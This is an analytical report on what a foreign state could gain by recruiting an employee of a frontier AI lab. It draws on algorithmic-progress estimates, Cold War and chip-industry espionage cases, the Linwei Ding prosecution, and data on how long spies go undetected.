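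The highest figures come from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly the computing needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. For each score on a combined index of tests, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least computing so far. The computing needed fell 16× a year on the median line and about 60× on a weighted average of all the lines. His overall guess, according to MIRI, is 20×, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2× and 200×.

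Some of these lines depend on very few models. The computing needed for a score of 45 fell by about 30,000× a year, and for a score of 50 by about 2×, based on two models released five weeks apart. Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone study, objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 drove the result, because their developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still got 44× and 16×, and Shah withdrew the objection. Shah still thought the figures were too high, partly because developers may train newer models to do well on the tests, but he agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

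Much of the spread in the estimates comes from what each study counts. The 2024 estimate leaves out post-training, where developers have recently made many of their gains. Scher includes models trained on other models' outputs, while Ho and colleagues removed those they could identify. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the rate at around 10× a year, with a likely range of 2× to 50×, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

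He also criticizes one of his earlier papers for implicitly assuming that every lab's methods were equally good at any given time, which would mean that no lab had methods worth stealing.

The catch-up rate matters most for a state whose developers are behind, because it suggests how soon they would have caught up without a spy. The rate includes any help they get from distillation. If labs prevented distillation, catching up would probably take longer, and each stolen insight would be worth more.

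### From a yearly rate to months of advantage

Suppose a stolen insight cuts the computing needed for training by a factor g, and methods improve by a factor r each year. After t years of ordinary progress, developers will have saved r^t. Setting that equal to g and solving for t gives the months of progress that the insight is worth:

months = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models gave a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on tests of science and mathematics. If efficiency ordinarily improves 10× a year, that gain equals 12 × ln(10) / ln(10), or 12 months of progress. The table gives the result for other rates, and for an insight that only halves the computing needed.

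| Estimate | Rate per year | Months for a twofold saving | Months for a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | 3× | 7.6 | 25 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 4.6 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 3.6 | 12 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 3.0 | 10 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2.0 | 7 |

Scher tested his rate on two models from Alibaba. Qwen3-30B was trained with about a tenth of the computing used for Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the tests. At 60× a year, this improvement should have taken 7.1 months, and it took about 7.5. At 3× a year, it would have taken about two years. However, this is only one pair of models, and the newer one reasons before it answers, so some of its computing has moved from training to use.

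These figures in months assume the developer's stock of chips stays the same. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. If a developer kept up that pace while its methods improved 3× a year, its effective compute would grow 15× a year, and a tenfold insight would be worth about 10 months instead of 25. An insight therefore saves more time for a developer that can't easily get more chips.

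### How soon rivals find the same thing

The months in the table measure the size of the jump, not how long it stays exclusive. For reasoning models, the period of exclusivity was much shorter.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. Distillation may explain part of that speed. DeepSeek had also started early. In February 2024 it published a reinforcement learning method for improving a model's mathematics, which it later used to train R1.

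A recruit could have known about the work well before September. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff regarded a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and later that the company had renamed it Strawberry, the code name for what became o1. R1 came out 14 months after the first report. If a recruit had passed on the method at the start of that period, his state might have had most of a year more than the release dates suggest. Every rival could see from the press reports that something was there, but they still took until late 2024 to produce anything comparable, so that hint was evidently much less useful than the method.

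Matching a model's scores is also easier than matching its usefulness. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the Chinese models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. If that is right, the lead in usefulness lasted well over a year.

The leading American labs are also close to one another. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, a spread of roughly four months. Insights may spread quickly between labs, or each lab may have different secrets of about equal value. In the second case, a recruit at any one of them could still deliver something its rivals lack.

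China's lag is usually measured by how far open-weight models trail closed ones, since the strongest open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026), a Japanese trade report. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, it had estimated three months.

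Other measurements of the gap differ. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on hacking tasks. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models*, which compared public tests with private ones, concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Four months is therefore probably nearer the low end for general ability.

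All of these figures compare released models, and a recruit works with unreleased ones. The gap between what two developers have in hand is roughly

lag between releases + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its own back

If a rival had tested a model for one month and released it four months after GPT-4, matching GPT-4's performance, it would have been nine months behind, because OpenAI had been using GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for six weeks instead, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, the gap would have been four and a half months. @IT reports that developers of open-weight models are taking longer to publish the weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons, so the follower's delay matters more than it used to.

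Even the corrected gap covers only finished models. By the time a model is finished, researchers at the leading lab are working on methods for the next one, and a recruit among them can describe those methods before any model uses them. These insights stay useful longest, although some will turn out not to work.

### What the recipient needs

The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularized the term "absorptive capacity" in 1990 for a company's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the company already knows, so a firm that does its own research learns more from other people's research. A recipient of stolen AI know-how also needs chips and data to use it.

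DeepSeek trained R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3, a base model it had finished only in December 2024. If a spy had given DeepSeek OpenAI's method a year earlier, the company would have had no base model as good to apply it to. Epoch AI similarly argues that reasoning training and human feedback would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4. A state without a strong base model of its own could start from an open one, which was hardly possible in 2023. Whichever model it uses, its engineers have to supply the tacit knowledge themselves.

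Epoch AI argues that much of the measured algorithmic progress comes from better training data, some of it written by other models, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. In about an hour, a recruit could explain how his lab chooses and mixes its data. The recipient would then have to pay experts to write similar examples or use a strong model to generate them. China's large companies can afford this, and according to @IT, the government also supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through channels that include a state fund of about $8 billion.

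### Chips and export controls

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and the rules have changed repeatedly. Washington barred sales of Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022 and, a year later, of the weaker versions Nvidia had made for China. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind those that American labs were then buying. The next month, the Commerce Department began considering license applications for it case by case. Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips and has at times discouraged them from buying Nvidia's. Some Chinese companies have rented computing in Southeast Asia, and smugglers have brought in restricted chips. It is therefore hard to tell from the licensing rules how many chips Chinese developers can use in late 2026.

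Chinese companies' models are a better, though indirect, guide to how much computing power they have. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion weights, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier on Raschka's measure. Training models of that size and quality takes a lot of advanced chips, wherever the chips are. The best Chinese companies may have much less computing power than OpenAI or Google, but they have enough to test most of what a recruit could tell them.

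Some analysts expect a shortage of chips to make efficiency secrets more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen insights can help a country offset its weaker hardware. A California lab that misses a twofold efficiency gain can buy more chips, while a Chinese lab may be unable to get them at any price. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Epoch AI. A developer with few chips can run few large tests, so it would gain a lot from a recruit who knew which ideas had failed at large scale.

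The opposing argument is that many methods are useful only with a great deal of computing power. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others, compared old and new methods in small training runs. Most of the innovations tested gave modest computing savings that did not depend on scale, less than tenfold combined. The savings from two others, the transformer and the rebalancing of model size and training text that DeepMind found with Chinchilla, grew with the size of the run.

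Compared with the older design it replaced, a modern transformer saved 6.3× in computing on a run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26× on a run 30 times as large, according to Epoch AI. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of the computing used in the larger run would have saved about 10×, which is less than half the benefit but still a very good reason to switch. These runs were tiny by current standards, and the researchers extrapolated far beyond them to estimate savings at the frontier.

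Hardware can also make a secret harder to use. Google trains its models on chips it designs, and moving any American lab's code to Chinese-made chips takes a lot of work. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training. Code stolen from a lab that didn't use Huawei's chips would not have prevented those problems.

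Stolen methods also can't fully make up for a shortage of chips, because the lab they were stolen from still has them. A developer with a tenth of the lab's chips that stole every method would still have a tenth of the lab's effective compute, and could get ahead only by making discoveries of its own.

For China's leading developers, the first argument is stronger. They already train at a scale where most methods work, and they have the engineers to adapt them, so a chip shortage mainly raises the value of anything that saves computing or lets them skip an experiment. Methods that need the largest runs are the exception. But China's developers are only months behind, which limits how long any one insight can help them.

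A state with few chips and engineers is much further behind, so in principle it has more to gain, but it could use little beyond post-training methods and ways to run open models cheaply. A rich state that can lawfully buy American chips but has few experienced researchers would do better to hire the recruit outright.

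## What recruited technology sources have delivered

No public case shows what a recruit inside a frontier lab can deliver, so the nearest evidence is from state theft of technology in other industries. Most of it is court cases, which record what one person took but seldom what anybody built with it. East Germany is the exception because its foreign intelligence service kept a register of what its sources sent home. The register survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and two economists have compared it with the performance of East German industry.

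### The East German register

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the communist bloc, much as Washington now restricts AI chips. East Germany increasingly relied on theft to keep up. By the end of 1988, the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, had about 260 full-time staff working on science and technology and a large network of informants in the West. Most informants were salaried men with engineering or science degrees, often in the middle ranks of their companies.

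Glitz and Meyersson (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used the part of the register that covers science and technology. That part lists 189,725 items that sources supplied between 1968 and 1989, each with a date, the source's code name and keywords for the content. They assigned the most common keywords to 16 industrial sectors, which let them classify 151,627 of the items. About two-thirds of the classified items concerned computers and electronics.

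They then tested whether sectors that received more reports caught up faster with their West German counterparts. For each sector they estimated total factor productivity, which is the output that the quantity of labor and capital does not explain, and the gap in it between the two countries. Their main equation has roughly this form:

change in the gap over three years = ρ × (reports in the previous three years ÷ output) + other factors

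The other factors include the initial size of the gap, each sector's long-run trend, and patent applications, which stand in for each country's own research. The estimate of ρ is −0.049, with output measured in millions of euros. An increase of one standard deviation, or 1.4 reports per million euros of output, therefore narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.049, or about 6.9 percentage points.

The Stasi may have concentrated on sectors that were about to improve anyway. To check whether this explained the result, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the calculation with only the informants who were already active when the period began, then with cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting. Both methods gave somewhat larger effects. The reports also had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany benefited from them. Still, the result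 is based on 16 sectors and 240 overlapping three-year periods, and weighting the sectors by output instead of employment changes ρ from −0.049 to −0.076.

Estimates of the overall gain differ widely between versions of the same study. In 1989, West German industry was 189 percent more productive than East German industry. The 2017 paper estimates that this gap would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage, which means East German productivity would have been only about 2 percent lower. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank, cited another 2017 version that put the figure at 10.3 percent. The final version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson 2020), estimates that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage.

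The estimated effect of one standard deviation more reporting changed much less, from 6.9 to 7.3 points in a version that ITIF (2022) described. Most of the increase in the total therefore probably comes from how the economists calculated what would have happened without espionage. The 2020 figure is peer-reviewed and the best available, but it is clearly sensitive to method.

The averages also combine sectors with very different results. In computers and electronics, the 2017 paper estimates that the gap would have been 562 percent instead of 416, with productivity about 22 percent lower.

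ITIF reports that the program cost €11 million and created €5.8 billion in value, a return of more than 500 to one. The cost looks too low to cover the whole effort over two decades, since it comes to only about €42,000 for each of the 260 staff employed in 1988. Factories also had to pay for equipment and engineers to turn the reports into products. The ratio is better read as a sign that collection was cheap compared with what a state could gain from it.

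### A few reports carried most of the value

Glitz and Meyersson found that the gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality reports. The 2,968 sources identified in the register also varied widely in how much they sent. On average each supplied 52.3 items, but the median source supplied only four. The most productive, an informant code-named "Froebel" at the East German embassy in Washington, sent 5,344 items between 1982 and 1989.

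A source who reports more often has more chances to send something important, though one report from a minor source could have mattered more than everything Froebel sent. If one report in a hundred is important, a source who sends four has about a 4 percent chance of sending at least one important report (1 − 0.99⁴), and a source who sends 52 has about a 41 percent chance. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and a well-placed source would do better than a badly placed one. Even so, a state with a single recruit could easily get nothing important from him, while a state with dozens could count on a few successes without knowing in advance who would provide them.

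This makes it hard to apply the 13.3 percent to one person. That figure is the combined result of almost 3,000 sources over two decades, and hardly any of them would have contributed close to the average.

### What carries over to an AI lab

East Germany could get little Western technology through trade, foreign investment or migration, the usual ways countries learn from one another, so nearly everything its informants sent added to what its engineers could find out legally. A Chinese AI developer today can read American papers, hire people and train on the outputs of American models, so part of what a similar network sent would duplicate what it already had. The developer's gain would therefore probably be smaller than East Germany's.

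The value of a source's information also depends on how quickly the recipient can use it. Glitz and Meyersson estimated an effect of −0.049 over three years but only −0.031 over one year, presumably because factories took time to use what they received. An AI insight may become common knowledge within a year, but AI engineers can test it much faster than a factory can retool.

In the same study, espionage brought the largest gains in the sectors closest to the West German frontier, which fits the idea that a recipient must already know a good deal to benefit. The leading Chinese labs, a few months behind OpenAI or Anthropic, are in that position, but most other states are not.

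East Germany, which was further from the frontier, used recruited sources in its attempt to make a one-megabit memory chip. In November 1986, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state-owned optics and electronics company, asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. The Stasi had a branch office at the company to handle such requests. In 1988, sources code-named "Zelter" and "Joker" delivered manufacturing information and the technology for the chip, and the Stasi recorded the order as partly fulfilled. East Germany presented its first samples that September, about two years after Japanese companies had begun mass production, but it never made the chip in volume.

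The request system itself would suit a modern recruit, since engineers who were stuck could put their questions to him through the intelligence service.

Stolen technology also tended to displace East Germany's own research. The historian Kristie Macrakis, whose work Glitz and Meyersson discuss, considered the program a failure because money went into stealing technology instead of developing it and because secrecy hampered science. Glitz and Meyersson confirm the displacement but call the program a success because productivity still rose. Their measure stops in 1989, so it can't show whether the lost research would have harmed East Germany later. An AI developer that let a recruit choose its experiments would face a similar risk, because its own researchers would get less practice at judging which ideas are worth testing.

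### What the Soviet Union got and could not use

No one has made an equally careful estimate for the Soviet Union, but Colonel Vladimir Vetrov supplied an inside account of its technology collection. Vetrov, whom French intelligence code-named "Farewell," was an engineer who evaluated stolen technology for the KGB. In 1981 he began passing documents on the program to the French, eventually about 4,000 in all, and they shared them with the United States.

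Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council staff, reports in *The Farewell Dossier* that the KGB's technology collectors, known as Line X, had obtained thousands of documents and sample products since 1970 and had met two-thirds to three-quarters of the requests from Soviet industry and the military. He thought the Soviet military and civilian sectors were largely "running their research on that of the West." The losses included radar, computers, machine tools and semiconductors.

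By that measure the program was a great success, but the Soviets did not close the gap in computing. Weiss writes that they were more than a decade behind Western standards in computers and microelectronics around the time the program began. In 1994, Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, wrote that they had been 15 years behind. These estimates come from different people and are too imprecise to show that the gap widened, but two decades of successful collection evidently did not narrow it much.

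The Soviet Union had done better at copying machines that went out of date slowly. After the Second World War it reproduced the American B-29 bomber and a Rolls-Royce jet engine, which went into the MiG-15 fighter. The bomber was still useful after the several years it took to copy. But by the time Soviet factories could reproduce a computer or a chip, Western companies were selling better ones, and the factories had to start again with each new generation. AI models go out of date faster than computers or chips.

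Weiss also credits two former members of the Rosenberg spy network with setting up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry. Both were engineers who moved to the Soviet Union and worked there for decades, so they could teach, which a recruit reporting to a handler can't easily do. Even with their help, the industry fell far behind.

The Soviets never got the designs for a Western supercomputer through espionage, and they couldn't build one of their own. From 1974, American policy barred the sale of the most powerful computers while allowing somewhat better ordinary machines, which left espionage as the way to get the most advanced technology. *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (The Diplomat, 2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends instead of lasting progress.

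The Soviet military program may not have needed spies to get many of the Western documents it acquired. A US government assessment published in 1985 estimated that the program acquired roughly 100,000 a year, about 90 percent of them unclassified. Unclassified documents can still be secret, since company secrets are seldom classified, but many of these must have been available to anyone who asked. The number of documents a collection program acquires is therefore a poor measure of what its secret sources add.

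A state that depends on stolen technology also has to trust it, which leaves it open to sabotage. Once the CIA had a list of the technology the Soviets wanted, Weiss proposed supplying items that would look genuine and later fail. He writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Weiss helped invent the scheme, so his claim that it was a great success and went undetected calls for some caution. A modern lab that discovered a recruit could similarly feed him a plausible but wrong account of which methods work. The state's engineers might lose a few weeks of computing before they noticed. They would then have reason to doubt everything else the recruit had sent, including the parts that were true.

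### Engineers who took chip know-how to a rival

Making memory chips is probably the closest industrial parallel to training a large model, because both depend on hundreds of settings that a company finds by expensive trial and error. The best-documented case of staff taking such know-how abroad involves the American company Micron. In 2015, the president of its Taiwanese subsidiary joined UMC, a Taiwanese chip maker. UMC then agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese company building its first plant, and the former Micron executive hired Micron engineers for the project.

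US prosecutors alleged that one of the engineers had taken more than 900 Micron files, and they valued the stolen secrets at up to $8.75 billion. In 2020, UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft, paid a $60 million fine, and acknowledged that its employees had used Micron's information in their new work. A judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024 because prosecutors had not proved their case.

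Jinhua got little out of the arrangement. In October 2018, the US government cut the company off from American equipment, UMC stopped helping, and work at the plant stopped before mass production began. Even with Micron's know-how, Jinhua could not do without American tools. A Chinese AI lab is less exposed to such a cutoff because it already owns its chips, but it would also need foreign hardware to train anything larger.

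A more recent Korean case seems to have turned out better for the recipient. In December 2025, South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people over the transfer of Samsung's 10-nanometer-class memory technology to CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips. They alleged that a Samsung researcher who left for CXMT had written out several hundred steps of the manufacturing process by hand, and that CXMT's engineers then adapted them to their own machines. According to the prosecutors, CXMT began mass-producing this class of memory in 2023, about seven years after it was founded.

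Not all of the accused had been tried when the allegations became public, and prosecutors have an incentive to stress the value of what a defendant took. If the prosecutors are right, though, the case is a good model of how know-how moves. The notes gave CXMT a starting point and former Samsung employees were there to explain them, but the work still took years.

### Twitter: a source who could answer questions

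The recruits at Twitter, now called X, delivered information their handlers could use immediately. According to US prosecutors, people working for the Saudi government approached two employees in 2014 and 2015. Ahmad Abouammo managed relations with journalists and celebrities in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah was an engineer who helped keep the service running. Neither job required looking up the personal details of the government's critics.

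Prosecutors said Alzabarah met a Saudi official in Washington in May 2015 and began collecting user data within about a week of returning to California. Over the next six months he looked at more than 6,000 accounts, including at least 33 on which the Saudi authorities had made emergency requests for information. The data included email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses, which a government can often use to identify the person behind an anonymous account. Alzabarah left for Saudi Arabia in December 2015 and has not stood trial. Abouammo received a luxury watch and at least $300,000. A jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

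The payment is less than a third of the $1 million that RAND allows for an entire operation by an attacker at its third level. The state needed no engineers, factories or chips to benefit, because it could name a critic and an employee could find the record. What it obtained depended only on the employee's access, so a man who maintained servers was more useful than one with better contacts.

Research direction is the part of an AI lab's knowledge that most resembles this. A handler can ask whether a project is still running, when a model will be ready or which approach the lab has given up, and can understand the answer without special equipment. This information goes out of date faster than a phone number, which may identify a dissident for years. A launch date loses its value on the day of the launch.

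Training methods work differently, and so do the plans for a data center, as the Google case illustrates.

### Google: what Linwei Ding took

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer working on its supercomputing data centers. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023 he copied confidential material to a personal cloud account. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the material as detailed information on Google's own AI chips, its systems built from graphics processors, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

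The amount taken depends on what is counted. The Justice Department puts the secrets at more than 2,000 pages, while Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. At trial, both sides argued over 105 documents that allegedly contained trade secrets, so the larger figures probably include material that nobody claimed was a trade secret.

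Around June 2022, Ding was discussing becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company. In 2023, while still working at Google, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In a document from that November quoted by Mint, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it." According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026), Google learned of the company in December 2023, shortly after Ding promoted it at a conference in China, and cut off his access.

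The main legal question became whether Ding stole for the Chinese government. In January 2026, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Prosecutors said he meant to work with two state-controlled entities. He had also applied to a government talent program in Shanghai in late 2023, promising to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, but he had copied the files months before that. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding meant to benefit the government when he took the files. The evidence suggested only that he later developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government," according to the ruling as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

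The theft convictions stood. In June the judge had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On September 1, the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, NDTV Profit reports.

On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a startup program) and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Beijing said China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

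### Why the sentence was so short

The Vietnamese news site Soha reports in *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* that prosecutors had asked for 70 months and the probation office for no more than six. The standard range was zero to six months, and Chhabria went above it because he thought it understated how serious the theft was. Press reports of the hearing do not explain why the range was so low, but the federal sentencing guidelines suggest a reason.

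The sentencing guidelines give each offense a level. Theft of trade secrets starts at level 6, and the level rises with the loss the thief caused or intended, whichever is greater. For someone with no criminal record, a range of zero to six months covers every level up to 8. A loss of just over $150,000 would have added ten levels and produced a range of 21 to 27 months. The court must therefore have attributed almost no loss to the theft, or none that it could measure.

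Chhabria ordered Ding to pay Google more than $189,000, according to Mint. Counting that amount as loss would have raised Ding's sentencing range, so it probably covered expenses that the guidelines exclude from loss, such as Google's help with the investigation. Ding's lawyers argued that the case for a long sentence rested on speculative evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*).

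Google's loss was small because it still had its designs and its lead, and the thief's company never competed with it. The files could still have been valuable to others. The legal calculation would be much the same if a foreign state had learned a great deal from them without noticeably affecting Google's business.

In Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, prosecutors say the files would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer. His lawyer compared them to a single piece of a complex puzzle, arguing that the value came from the billions Google had spent on its infrastructure and that much of the technology was already in its patents. Both may be right, depending on who received the files. A startup could not have built Google's chips from a description of them. A state with its own chip designers and a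 manufacturer might have found much it could use, particularly in the software that coordinates thousands of chips.

### Did his company build anything?

Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, according to *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. It apparently did not build a supercomputer. No public evidence shows that the platform used Google's technology or that customers relied on it, and Ding's lawyers have since called the company defunct.

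The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake, but MiraclePlus denies investing. The department also says Zhisuan knowingly took part in or benefited from significant theft. Ding has argued that he never disclosed the secrets to anyone, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) quotes his lawyers telling the jury that for months "he apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did."

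Ding's theft, one of the largest known by an employee of an AI developer, produced no publicly known benefit for any state. He had the access a recruit would have, but no intelligence service supporting him. He chose the files himself, had to persuade investors that he could use them, and advertised his plans in public. A handler would have told him what Chinese engineers lacked and kept him quiet, and the files would have gone to people with the money and staff to test them. The case is therefore poor evidence of what a state could do with stolen files, though it is useful evidence of how much one engineer can copy.

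### The cases nobody knows about

Ding's case also illustrates a bias in the record. Most known cases come from arrests, and careful sources are much less likely to end up in court. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the acquittal ruling, which described his theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." A Chinese intelligence officer's attempt to get jet engine secrets from GE Aviation is public because the FBI caught him, so the best-documented attempt on that company is one that failed.

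The law further distorts the record. American prosecutors have to prove what a thief intended when he took the secret. Adams and Brown (2026) note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine that proof. Some people who worked for a state may therefore appear in the record as ordinary thieves, or be missing from it because prosecutors chose not to bring a case.

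The East German and Soviet programs are known in much more detail because outsiders obtained the thieves' own records, East Germany's after the state collapsed and the Soviet Union's through a defector. No comparable records are available for any current program aimed at AI. Such records would probably include successes that the targeted companies never noticed.

The East German register puts some limit on how much successful spying could be missing from the arrest record. It includes sources nobody had caught, and more than half of them supplied no more than a handful of items. The Stasi handled its sources cautiously, and most had trouble getting access to anything important. A recruit at an AI lab may do better, because one employee there can often see far more than an engineer at a West German factory could. But if the pattern holds, the unknown cases include a few very productive sources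 and many who delivered almost nothing.

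## The risk of exposure

A recruit supplies his handlers only until he loses his access, someone exposes him, or he stops out of fear. How long he lasts therefore affects what he delivers, as does what he can reach. Each time he collects information, he adds some risk of exposure. Copying files usually leaves a record on the company's systems, and copying many files leaves a longer one, while a conversation outside the office leaves none there. Once the company discovers him, it also learns something about what the state wanted and can change its own plans.

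If the chance of exposure is the same every month, h, then the chance that the recruit is still in place after n months is (1 − h)^n, and he lasts 1/h months on average. That average is 50 months at a monthly risk of 2 percent and 10 months at 10 percent.

| Monthly chance of exposure | Average service | Half are gone after about | Still in place after 1 year | Still in place after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
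| 1% | 100 months | 69 months | 89% | 55% |
| 2% | 50 months | 34 months | 78% | 30% |
| 5% | 20 months | 14 months | 54% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 months | 7 months | 28% | 0.2% |

The average time before exposure is longer than the typical time because a few sources last for many years. In practice, the risk of exposure may fall as a recruit settles into a routine, or rise as colleagues grow suspicious of him.

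### How long American spies lasted

The best public figures come from PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research center that keeps a database of American citizens who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) analyzes 209 of them, grouped by when they began. Most passed government secrets to a foreign state, although the recent cases also include leaks to the press, export violations and economic espionage.

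| Began spying | People | Caught before passing anything | Under 1 year | 1 to 4.9 years | 5 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 | 14 | 23 | 25 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 | 14 | 22 | 12 |

Of the 48 people in the latest group who did pass information, 34 continued for at least a year and 12 for at least five. If the monthly risk h is constant, (1 − h)^12 = 34/48 gives h = 2.8 percent, and (1 − h)^60 = 12/48 gives 2.3 percent. These estimates are close, so a constant risk describes these careers fairly well. They imply an average career of about 35 to 44 months.

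The real risk to an active spy was probably lower. The database records how long people spied, not how long they went undetected, so someone who spied for three years and fell under suspicion ten years later counts as three years. It also leaves out everyone who was never caught. According to *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), some known cases remain classified, and the government has chosen not to prosecute others, often to keep secrets out of open court.

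Herbig finds it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37 percent in the first group to 18 percent in the last. Part of that fall may appear only because the data ended in 2015. A careful spy who began in 2008 could still have been working undetected then, and would be counted among the long careers only after his arrest.

Employees of a private company also differ from the people in the database, which covers only US citizens and so would exclude Linwei Ding of Google and Ali Alzabarah of Twitter. Companies may dismiss a suspect quietly, as the US government often did with its own spies until the mid-1970s. OpenAI did not report its 2023 breach to the FBI, and nobody outside the labs knows how many employees they have dismissed on suspicion of spying.

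Recruits were less likely than volunteers to be caught on their first attempt. Of the 150 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 39 were caught on their first attempt, and 36 of them had volunteered. Some of these volunteers had contacted a Soviet embassy without realizing that the FBI was watching it. Only three of the 54 recruits were caught at that stage, and a foreign intelligence service had recruited only one of the three. But the study does not count failed approaches in which an employee refused and reported the contact, because that employee had not committed espionage.

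Background checks did little to find people who were already spying. At least six spies passed security screening and kept their clearances while working for another state. Herbig and Wiskoff say that very few people who apply for access to secrets intend to betray them, so they recommend putting more effort into reassessing experienced staff. Reports from colleagues led to some arrests, but other spies were able to continue because colleagues were reluctant to report them.

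### Copying and talking

Google confronted Ding in December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying files. According to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, the company learned that month of files he had uploaded. By then he had allegedly taken more than 500. The uploads exposed him, but a state running him would already have had the files for months.

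Western intelligence officials warned Twitter executives that Alzabarah had grown close to Saudi operatives, according to The Indian Express' *Former Twitter employees charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia*. Twitter put him on leave but did not find direct evidence that he had handed over data. He had been looking up accounts for about six months.

No publicly known case at an AI developer began with the company noticing that an employee had described his work to a foreign service. That could mean that talking is safer, or that it is very hard to prove. Talking also shifts the risk to the recruit's contact with a handler, whom the FBI may be watching.

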